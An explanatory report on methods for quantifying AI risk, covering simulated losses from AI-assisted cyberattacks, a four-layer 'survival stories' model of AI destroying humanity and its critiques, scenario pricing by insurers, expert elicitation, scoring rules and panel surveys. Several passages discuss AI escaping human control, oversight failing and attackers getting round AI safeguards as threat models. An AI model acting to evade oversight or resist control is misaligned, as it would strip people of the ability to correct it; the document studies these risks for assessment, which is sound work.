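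The study estimated the effect of AI at two levels of capability. The first was that of the best systems of October 2025, which could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The second was that of an AI able to solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. With the 2025 systems, the expected loss was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase.

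In the ransomware scenario, the result also depended heavily on who supplied the inputs. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the inputs together could make the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, and a gap this large is a good reason to follow that advice.

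### How simulation produces a distribution of losses

An assessor could simply multiply everybody's best guesses, but the answer would usually be too low. Experts tend to report the value they consider most likely. For a quantity that could turn out far higher than expected but not far lower, the mean is above that value. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers for such quantities, with the mean given by:

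mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here a and b are the curve's lowest and highest possible values, and m is its most likely value. Suppose three inputs each have a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 9. The most likely values multiply to 8. But each input has a mean of 3, so if the inputs are independent, the expected product is 27.

Monte Carlo simulation estimates the whole distribution of losses from repeated random draws. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's curves, multiplies the values according to the model and records the loss. After many runs, the assessor can calculate the average loss, or the share of runs in which the loss exceeded a given amount.

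Each run takes all its estimates from a single expert because people who give a high answer to one question may also give high answers to others. If an optimist expects 100 successful attacks costing $100,000 each, and a pessimist expects 1,000 costing $1 million each, their totals are $10 million and $1 billion, which average $505 million. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average cost per attack would give only $302.5 million.

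When human experts supplied the inputs for the ransomware scenario, more than three-quarters of the simulation runs gave a loss below the average.

The random draws in such a distribution represent the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, not chance variation in losses from year to year. If 10% of the runs exceed $1 billion, there is a 10% chance that the *expected* annual loss exceeds $1 billion. The chance of losing that much in a particular year could be quite different. For example, an attack with a known 5% chance each year of costing $10 billion has an expected annual loss of $500 million. No run would exceed $1 billion, even though there is a 5% chance of losing $10 billion in any given year.

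A second set of random draws, simulating what happens in each year, would solve this problem. Murray and colleagues mention this extension but leave it out for simplicity. Even so, they present the method in their abstract as a way to state the probability that annual damage will exceed a given amount. A regulator who wants to set a limit on that probability should ask for the second set of draws.

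### Subtracting the harm that would happen anyway

Criminals used ransomware long before they had AI. In the invented example, $40 million of the $79.2 million loss would have occurred without AI, so AI adds $39.2 million. Ignoring that baseline would overstate the harm from AI and could lead an assessor to the wrong priorities. A type of crime that costs $500 million a year with or without AI would look worse than one whose annual cost AI raises from nothing to $100 million, yet restricting AI would reduce losses only from the second.

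The right baseline depends on the decision. Murray and colleagues compare the world with AI to a world in which attackers get no significant help from it, which suits a question about AI as a whole. A company deciding whether to release one more model needs to know how much risk the model adds beyond existing models, since criminals can already use those.

For some threats the baseline is zero. AI systems cannot escape human control in a world without AI, and some attacks may be impossible without it. The whole risk from such a threat counts as added by AI, but the assessor has no record of past cases to build on. The estimate also cannot be a multiple of the baseline, since any multiple of zero is zero, so it has to be an absolute amount that the assessor can defend.

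Subtraction also goes wrong if the two sides are estimated in different ways. For state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, Murray and colleagues found that the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss. This was partly because the language model's estimates allowed for AI tools misleading or slowing down the attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which can lower the mean by itself. Suppose the baseline for an input runs from 1 to 15 with a most likely value of 2, and the estimate with AI runs from 1 to 5 with a most likely value of 3. The most likely value has risen from 2 to 3, but the mean has fallen from 4 to 3. An assessor who finds that AI makes crime less harmful should check whether the result comes from a difference like this in the ranges.

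In other respects the method probably overstates what AI adds. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, arguing that attackers can currently get around most safeguards. They also do not model defenders using AI to improve security, arguing that attackers will adopt AI faster. If safeguards improve, an assessor could multiply the relevant inputs by the chance that attackers get past the safeguards.

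### Four survival stories

The ransomware calculation starts from many past attacks. The destruction of humanity has no such record and no annual frequency. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate its probability by listing the ways in which humanity could survive and asking how likely it is that all of them fail. They describe four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
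- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each story acts as a layer of protection, and one working layer is enough. With T, C, A and O for the four stories, the probability of destruction is:

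P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each possibly biased. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, and is destroyed if all four land tails.

If each layer has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work through several sets of assumptions. The table gives the chance that each layer *works*:

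| Point of view | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Over four layers, their estimates of the probability of destruction differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. The calculation therefore can't settle the disagreement, but it shows what someone must believe to consider the risk small. For example, a person who thinks there is an even chance of extremely powerful AI can put the risk at 5% or less only if they also think alignment or oversight is at least 90% likely to work.

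These figures cover a few thousand years, so they are not directly comparable with a forecast for this century. "Destruction" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. Those outcomes are not equally bad, so to calculate expected harm, the assessor still has to divide the probability among them and estimate the loss in each.

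### Missing stories and layers that depend on each other

Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, objects that the list of survival stories may be incomplete. Many extremely powerful AI systems, some hostile and beyond anyone's control, might keep one another in check. Humanity would then survive without a plateau, general alignment or human oversight in the usual sense. Leaving out such stories makes destruction look too likely, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound.

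Adding a fifth survival story called "anything else" would complete the list, but Dung argues that nobody can estimate the chance of survival in ways they haven't thought of. Dung suggests also listing the ways AI could destroy humanity and adding up their probabilities. This list will be incomplete too, so the total is a lower bound on the probability of destruction, while the survival stories give an upper bound. The true probability should be between them, and if the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

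In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept rival AI systems as a fifth survival story and agree that their result is in principle an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They give the example of someone wondering whether a friend will come to a party. That person can list the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and will rarely be wrong because of a reason they left out.

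The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have plenty of experience of friends missing parties but none of a civilisation surviving extremely powerful AI. Still, a missing story would have to be quite promising to change the conclusion. To bring the moderate optimist's 6.25% below 1%, it would need more than an 84% chance of working after the other four had failed. The result is also an upper bound only if the probabilities for the listed stories are right. If they are too optimistic, the risk could be higher.

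Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that they may be too hopeful, because the layers depend on one another. People will probably need AI to oversee powerful AI, and that only works if the AI they use is aligned. Suppose oversight has a 50% chance of working, and half of that chance comes from methods that rely on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, those methods are useless and the chance drops to 25%. The probability of destruction is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%, which is 1.5 times the 6.25% figure. Grossi adds that a ban on powerful AI is a crude form of oversight. If a third of the chance of oversight comes from bans, a third from aligned AI and a third from everything else, only the last third remains after the other layers fail, and the probability of destruction is 10.4%.

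This doesn't show that the formula is wrong, because Cappelen and colleagues already ask for the chance that each layer fails *given* that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who has thought about a world without aligned AI and still gives oversight a 50% chance of failing can keep the original answer. Grossi's example shows how people can arrive at 50% without thinking about that world. The example's figures also depend on treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, which Grossi admits is controversial, and dividing oversight into different categories would change them.

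Grossi also doubts that anyone can put a sensible number on the stories left off the list. Adding one unknown story with a 50% chance of working halves the risk to 3.125%. But if that story is really four separate ones, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that the risk should be stated only under an explicit assumption about unknown stories. For example, an assessor can report "6.25% if the four stories are the only ones" and show how the figure changes if there are others.

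Trying one route to survival can also affect the others. Grossi imagines that an accident leads governments to restrict AI research, but a powerful system eventually emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Safety researchers have fallen behind in the meantime, so oversight is less likely to work. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of working, which leaves a 25% risk if nobody attempts a ban. An attempted ban has a 30% chance of success, but if it fails, the chance that oversight works falls to 30%. The risk is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 24.5%, so the attempt lowers it by only half a percentage point. Assessors comparing policies should therefore estimate the whole chain separately for each one. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probability of destruction given a particular strategy may be the more useful number.

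Other critics question the inputs or the definition of the outcome. Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that extremely powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity. They reply that they meant only to argue for a lower probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail. Kate Vredenburgh points out that humanity might survive with very low welfare for a long time. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of existential risk leaves this out, so an assessor who adopts it would need to count such a future separately.

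### Having insurers price imagined catastrophes

The methods so far require somebody to think of the scenario first. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the central difficulty with advanced AI. For a new drug, regulators know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. For AI, many possible disasters have never happened, and nobody has thought of them. People also tend to base their idea of the worst case on past experience.

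Their proposal borrows from terrorism insurance in the United States, where a federal programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In the 2024 exercise, insurers had to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive material over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions gave the exact street corner and wind direction so each insurer could work out which customers would be affected.

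Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to do this regularly for AI. One team would describe possible catastrophes in detail, including their causes and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, who decide what to charge for covering a risk, would then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the process would repeat with new scenarios. The aim is to inform judgement, even if no insurance is ever sold.

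In the simple version of their model, the total loss up to time t is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate and the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many occur, the expected total loss is the rate times the length of time times the average loss. A scenario with a one in 2,000 chance each year and an average loss of $100 billion would add $50 million a year to the estimate, but only once someone had thought of it.

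Carpenter and colleagues also recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. This seems sensible, since people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely. The researchers expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because an alarming idea has to be turned into a specific account, and someone else then estimates its probability and losses.

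The comparison with terrorism insurance covers only part of the task, however. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate what an attack would cost if it happened, not how likely it is. They can estimate the cost because they know where their customers are and what their policies cover. Underwriters pricing an AI catastrophe would also have to estimate its probability, with no past cases to guide them, and they often wouldn't know who would suffer the losses.

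The detail that helps underwriters estimate the cost also makes the probability harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, but the chance of some similar attack on some American city is higher. Underwriters need to price the whole group of similar events and use the detailed story as an example. Otherwise, they could assign the story either a probability too small to matter or one that belongs to a much broader event. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their approach cannot remove the deepest uncertainty, but it can add scenarios to the list and give people specific estimates to dispute.

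### Signs of a bad decomposition

A list of possible paths is suspect if it leaves no room for ones nobody has thought of. Omitting a survival story makes destruction look too likely, and omitting a method of attack makes an attack look too unlikely. If an attacker has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. A third such route would raise it to 27.1%. Risk modellers often include an extra term for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also don't claim that their method suits diffuse harms that develop through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. The method would therefore not cover much of Bales's polycrisis, even leaving aside how separate harms affect one another.

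Analysts can check a threat model against real losses. If a model implies that AI has increased damage tenfold but consistent records show no change, Murray and colleagues would take that as strong evidence against the model. This check is less useful for attacks that are rare or that victims tend to hide.

Double counting can make an estimate too low or too high. Suppose security software stops half of all attacks. If the assessor includes this both in the chance of running malicious code and in a separate step for evading detection, the overall probability will be half what it should be. To avoid this, Murray and colleagues sometimes set the evasion step to 100%. Counting losses twice makes the estimate too high. One of their nine scenarios, in which criminals steal passwords and sell them, includes the damage from the buyers' ransomware attacks. Adding its result to a separate estimate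 for all ransomware would count that damage twice.

The hardest mistake to notice is using an unconditional probability where a conditional one belongs. Suppose an attack has three steps, with conditional probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, so that 10% of attempts succeed. If an assessor reads that 10% of all attempts complete the third step and uses 10% as that step's probability, the estimate falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%, because it counts failures at the first two steps twice.

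The same mistake can hide a common cause of failure across layers of protection. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if the same fault disables both. Assessors can guard against this by describing the earlier failures before asking about the next layer. They should ask an expert how likely oversight is to work if bans and alignment have already failed, and what caused those failures. If the expert's estimate doesn't change, the assessor should ask why the earlier failures make no difference.

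## Asking people for probabilities of events that have never happened

After breaking a threat model into events, the assessor needs a probability for each one. If an event has never happened, its probability usually has to come from people's judgement. Elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting that judgement. The assessor defines the event and a deadline, chooses respondents, questions each of them separately, has them share their reasons, lets them revise their answers and then combines the results.

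### The procedure in order

The definition of an event should be precise enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines extinction caused by AI as the human population falling below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. It also replaces the vague idea of an AI seeking power with a question that someone could settle, which is whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system costing more than $5 million after it does something like hoarding resources or manipulating people.

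The question writers looked for events that a definition would wrongly include or exclude. For instance, a power-seeking system that caused $4 million in damage would not count, but a much lower damage threshold might include trivial laboratory incidents.

Respondents are usually subject experts or superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on questions that have resolved. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes about 100 separate questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and the project that first identified superforecasters needed nine months to do so.

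People who agree to give probabilities may also differ from those who don't. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that three superforecasters had declined to join its 2022 tournament on existential risk because they thought the risks were negligible. He also said that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. An assessor should therefore record who refused and who dropped out.

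Respondents first answer alone so that nobody just follows the most confident speaker. For a quantity such as the number of deaths, the assessor can ask for the probability of each range, or for the value it has a 5%, 50% or 95% chance of falling below. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, describe the first format as the common one in forecasting tournaments and the second as an alternative.

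The assessor can also check whether each person's answers fit together. Someone who gives an accident a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the accident happens, has to put the overall chance of extinction at 2% or more. McCaslin and colleagues programmed their survey to prompt respondents to revise answers that broke this rule.

Respondents then exchange reasons and revise their forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. Some exchanges helped because one person pointed out a fact that another had forgotten. Others did not, as when an expert cited a philosopher's book and a superforecaster answered that this was only one person's opinion. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which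 time they had forgotten the details of their forecast.

### Scoring rules

Respondents need a reason to report what they really believe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that a rule that pays them in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened is improper. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by saying so, but 0.7 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

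Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and (f − p)² is smallest when f = p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their beliefs honestly.

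The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The score is ln f if the event happens and ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, and higher scores are better. This rule is also proper, because the expected score, p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), is highest when f = p.

These proofs apply to people who want the best expected score. A prize for the single best forecaster changes the incentive. If everyone else gives an event a 1% chance, someone who agrees with them but reports 0% will win 99% of the time.

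Proper rules may also fail because of how people respond to them. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) reported that one widely used rule systematically distorts people's answers, and *Replication* (2025) registers a repeat of their experiment. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that the beliefs people report depend on an uninformative default created by the question design, even when the incentives favour honesty.

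### Why rare events are hard to score

Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 1%. Their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of ten, but their scores may hardly differ at all:

| Score and outcome | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, nothing happens | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| Brier, catastrophe | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.018 |
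| Logarithmic, nothing happens | −0.001 | −0.010 | 0.009 |
| Logarithmic, catastrophe | −6.9 | −4.6 | 2.3 |

If the event doesn't happen, the Brier scores of a person who said 0.1% and a person who said 1% differ by only 0.000099, which gives neither of them much reason to think harder about which probability is right.

The Brier score can also rank a careless forecast above a fairly good one. Its expected value depends on the distance between the forecast and the true probability. If the true probability is p, a forecast of zero is off by p, and any forecast above 2p is off by more. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, note that zero then gets the better expected score. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event with a true probability of one in 1,000, for which a forecast of zero scores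 better on average than a forecast of one in 400. An assessor who used the one-in-400 forecast would overstate the expected harm by a factor of 2.5, but using zero would remove the harm from the calculation altogether.

Jewson wants meteorologists to replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, such as the logarithmic score, which gives minus infinity to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Serafini and colleagues think the choice should depend on what the forecasts are for, and suggest that the logarithmic score may be better where overconfidence could lead to deaths. But they note that a few surprising events can dominate comparisons that use measures based on likelihood.

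The logarithmic score is better for AI catastrophes because the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters so much. But no score can make up for a lack of events. Suppose 100 independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who said 0.1% every time will score better under either rule than someone who correctly said 1%.

### Scoring against another panel

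Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends also testing how well people predict one another's judgements. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to do this. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same.

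People could also earn the prize by agreeing on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work, and in each case no one would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the work, only the 500 million answer is stable.

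A forecaster might also leave out a fact that the other team seems unlikely to know. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. The organisers can keep membership anonymous to prevent friends on different teams from coordinating their answers.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. They told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy, a second that they would depend on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. The second group was about as accurate as the first, although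 it did slightly worse on a measure that used each person's full range of estimates.

This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it produces accurate forecasts of rare events. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened, so they had a reason to be accurate. No panel has that incentive when forecasting human extinction. If both teams share a mistaken view, their members will score well by repeating it. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to be biased, but those records come from more ordinary questions.

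### Conditional trees

Researchers can also ask about events that will resolve sooner and would change people's estimates of the distant one. McCaslin and colleagues organise such questions in conditional trees. Each branch represents whether an earlier event happens, and each path ends with the probability of the final outcome.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change their estimate considerably and were at least 10% likely. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with detailed rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose a smaller set for a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes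 per question and 11 experts answered a random selection.

The study ranked questions by their value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. With U for extinction and c for the earlier event:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how far the new probability, q, is from the old one, p. The researchers expressed the result as a percentage of the maximum, which a question reaches only if its answer settles whether extinction will happen.

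One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. They gave a 0.5% chance to an event in which AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money, and said the event would raise their estimate of extinction to 10%. Scenarios in which the event happens therefore made up half of their total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and their estimate would have to fall to about 0.05% if it did not happen. Because of this, the question of whether the event would happen scored 25% of the maximum for this person, even though they thought it very unlikely.

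For comparison, the researchers took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of something similar. It scored 6.3% of the maximum on average, compared with less than 0.3% for the best question from the websites.

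The averages depended heavily on a few people. The question about voting, travel and money came second with 3.6%, mostly because one superforecaster gave it 25%. No two questions in the main survey differed by a statistically significant amount once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The study is reasonable evidence that interviews produce better questions than choosing by popularity does, but it doesn't establish which question is best.

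The study also measured how people said they would change their minds, which may differ from how they do when the events occur. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this as the questions resolve in 2030.

Conditional answers do not show what causes what. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes that mask mandates save lives but predicts more deaths if a government introduces one, because governments do so when an epidemic is bad. Someone who thinks AI disasters lead to strict regulation could similarly expect more disasters in a world that has it. To estimate the effect of a policy, Karger and colleagues ask people to assume that it starts immediately and everything else stays the same. They used this wording with two teams of 12 skilled forecasters to compare 11 responses to COVID-19 and two combinations of them.

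### How the wording changes small probabilities

People often ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. Asking about an event therefore changes the probability people assign to it, which the Forecasting Research Institute calls a "Heisenberg effect" in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

The institute surveyed several hundred members of the public. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. The researchers then gave the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

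With a world population of eight billion, the first estimate for AI implies 160 million expected deaths, and the second implies about 267. Changing the question altered the expected number of deaths more than any plausible disagreement about the size of the loss would.

It is unclear whether either answer reflects what the respondents believed. The percentage format may have drawn them towards numbers between 1 and 99, and the examples towards tiny ones. When the researchers removed the least likely examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small.

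Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to one in 70,000. Karger said the correct figure was around one in 50,000.

When Karger spoke in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the institute's announcement, expected a weaker effect in these groups because experts already had views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still make a huge difference.

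An assessor can test respondents on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and see which format gives the most accurate answers. If that isn't possible, the assessor could give different groups different formats and report the results separately. It also makes sense to include examples both more and less likely than the event in question.

### Combining the answers

Suppose four respondents still disagree after discussion and give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The assessor could take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the assessor converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the four odds together, takes the fourth root and converts the result back into a probability.

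| Rule | Original answers | Lowest changed to 0.0001% | Highest changed to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3% | 15.3% | 25.3% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

The mean fits most naturally with expected harm. If the assessor thinks that one of the four is right but has no idea which, the probability of the event is the average of their answers. Expected harm is also linear in the probability, so multiplying the harm by the mean probability gives the average of the four expected harms. For an accident that would kill 1,000 people, the four answers imply 1, 10, 100 and 500 expected deaths, which average about 153.

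Critics of the mean can point out that one person's answer of 50% accounts for most of it. Without that answer, the mean would be 3.7%. The mean also barely changes when the most sceptical person lowers their estimate a thousandfold.

We can also treat the four answers as inaccurate measurements of the same thing. Suppose the correct probability is 1%, but half the respondents answer ten times too high (10%) and the other half ten times too low (0.1%). The mean of their answers is about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds is close to 1%. However, a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, even if the other respondents are confident that the risk is real.

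The rules also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose a warning sign appears that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Everyone should then triple their odds of catastrophe. This also triples the geometric mean of the odds, so the assessor can combine the answers before or after the update and get the same result. With the mean, updating the combined 15.3% gives 35%, but averaging the four updated answers gives 26%. A defender of the mean can explain the gap by noting that people who thought a catastrophe more likely also gave the warning sign a higher probability, so their answers should get more weight after it appears. With those weights, the average of the updated answers is also 35%.

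The disagreement is therefore about what the answers represent. If they come from rival theories, any of which could be right, the assessor should use the mean. If they are noisy guesses based on the same theory, the geometric mean of odds is more suitable. Estimates of AI catastrophe probably differ for both reasons. For expected harm, the mean is the safer default, because the other rules can hide a serious possibility that only a minority believes in. The assessor should still publish every answer and show how much the result depends on the highest one.

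Researchers summarize a group's forecasts in different ways. McCaslin and colleagues mostly use the mean, arguing that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger population. For the probabilities of some earlier events, however, they use the geometric mean of odds. Karger and colleagues score people against the median so that a few extreme forecasts do not affect the result.

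### Delphi, Cooke's method and adversarial collaboration

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, respondents answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and respondents may revise their answers. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a famous one without embarrassment. But people may move towards the group's median just to avoid being the exception, so the answers can converge without anyone learning anything. The assessor should keep the first-round answers and check whether people who changed their answers gave a reason.

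The mathematician Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to respondents who perform better on test questions whose answers the assessor knows but the respondents do not. For each question, respondents give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer. A respondent whose ranges contain only four of ten answers is overconfident and gets almost no weight. Among well-calibrated respondents, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

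The weights can matter more than anything said in discussion. If the respondents who answered 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% had weights of 60%, 30%, 10% and zero, the combined probability would be about 1.4%, instead of 15.3% with equal weights. That is an improvement only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real one. This is plausible for the number of ransomware attacks next year, because the assessor can write test questions about earlier years, but there are no earlier cases of human extinction by AI to write questions about.

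In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to work out why. They study each other's arguments and agree in advance on which nearer-term events would change their minds. This method is useful when respondents fall into opposing camps, because the average of their estimates would reflect a view that hardly anyone holds.

Karger described the institute's adversarial collaboration on AI in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Its 22 participants were in two camps whose estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 were about 25 percentage points apart. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but neither camp moved much. The researchers had hoped to find a question that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the gap. The participants forecast that the answer to the best question would narrow it by only about one percentage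 point on average. Karger concluded that the disagreement came mostly from different expectations about the longer term and different views of how the world works.

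## What expert panels and AI forecasters estimate, and how far to trust them

Panels' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from a fraction of a percent to more than 20%, partly because the panels were asked different questions. In one survey, a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe, while in another, more than 800 million people must die. Before using a panel's estimate, an assessor therefore has to check which event it refers to, what it assumes and who supplied it.

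### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel about AI every month. The aim is to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes superforecasters. Wave 9 of the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about major harms.

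*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both saw a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. They most often expected it to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

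The two thresholds in this question are very unequal. The crash of one small airliner can kill 50 people, but few disasters cost $100 billion. By comparison, Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he and his co-authors at Harvard define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An accident would usually reach the Wave 9 threshold for deaths long before the one for financial damage. The 62% is therefore largely a forecast of something on the scale of an air crash, and multiplying it by the losses from a global disaster would badly overstate the expected harm.

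A separate question covered global disasters. It asked for the chance that, within some five-year period, AI kills more than a tenth of the people who were living when the period began. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

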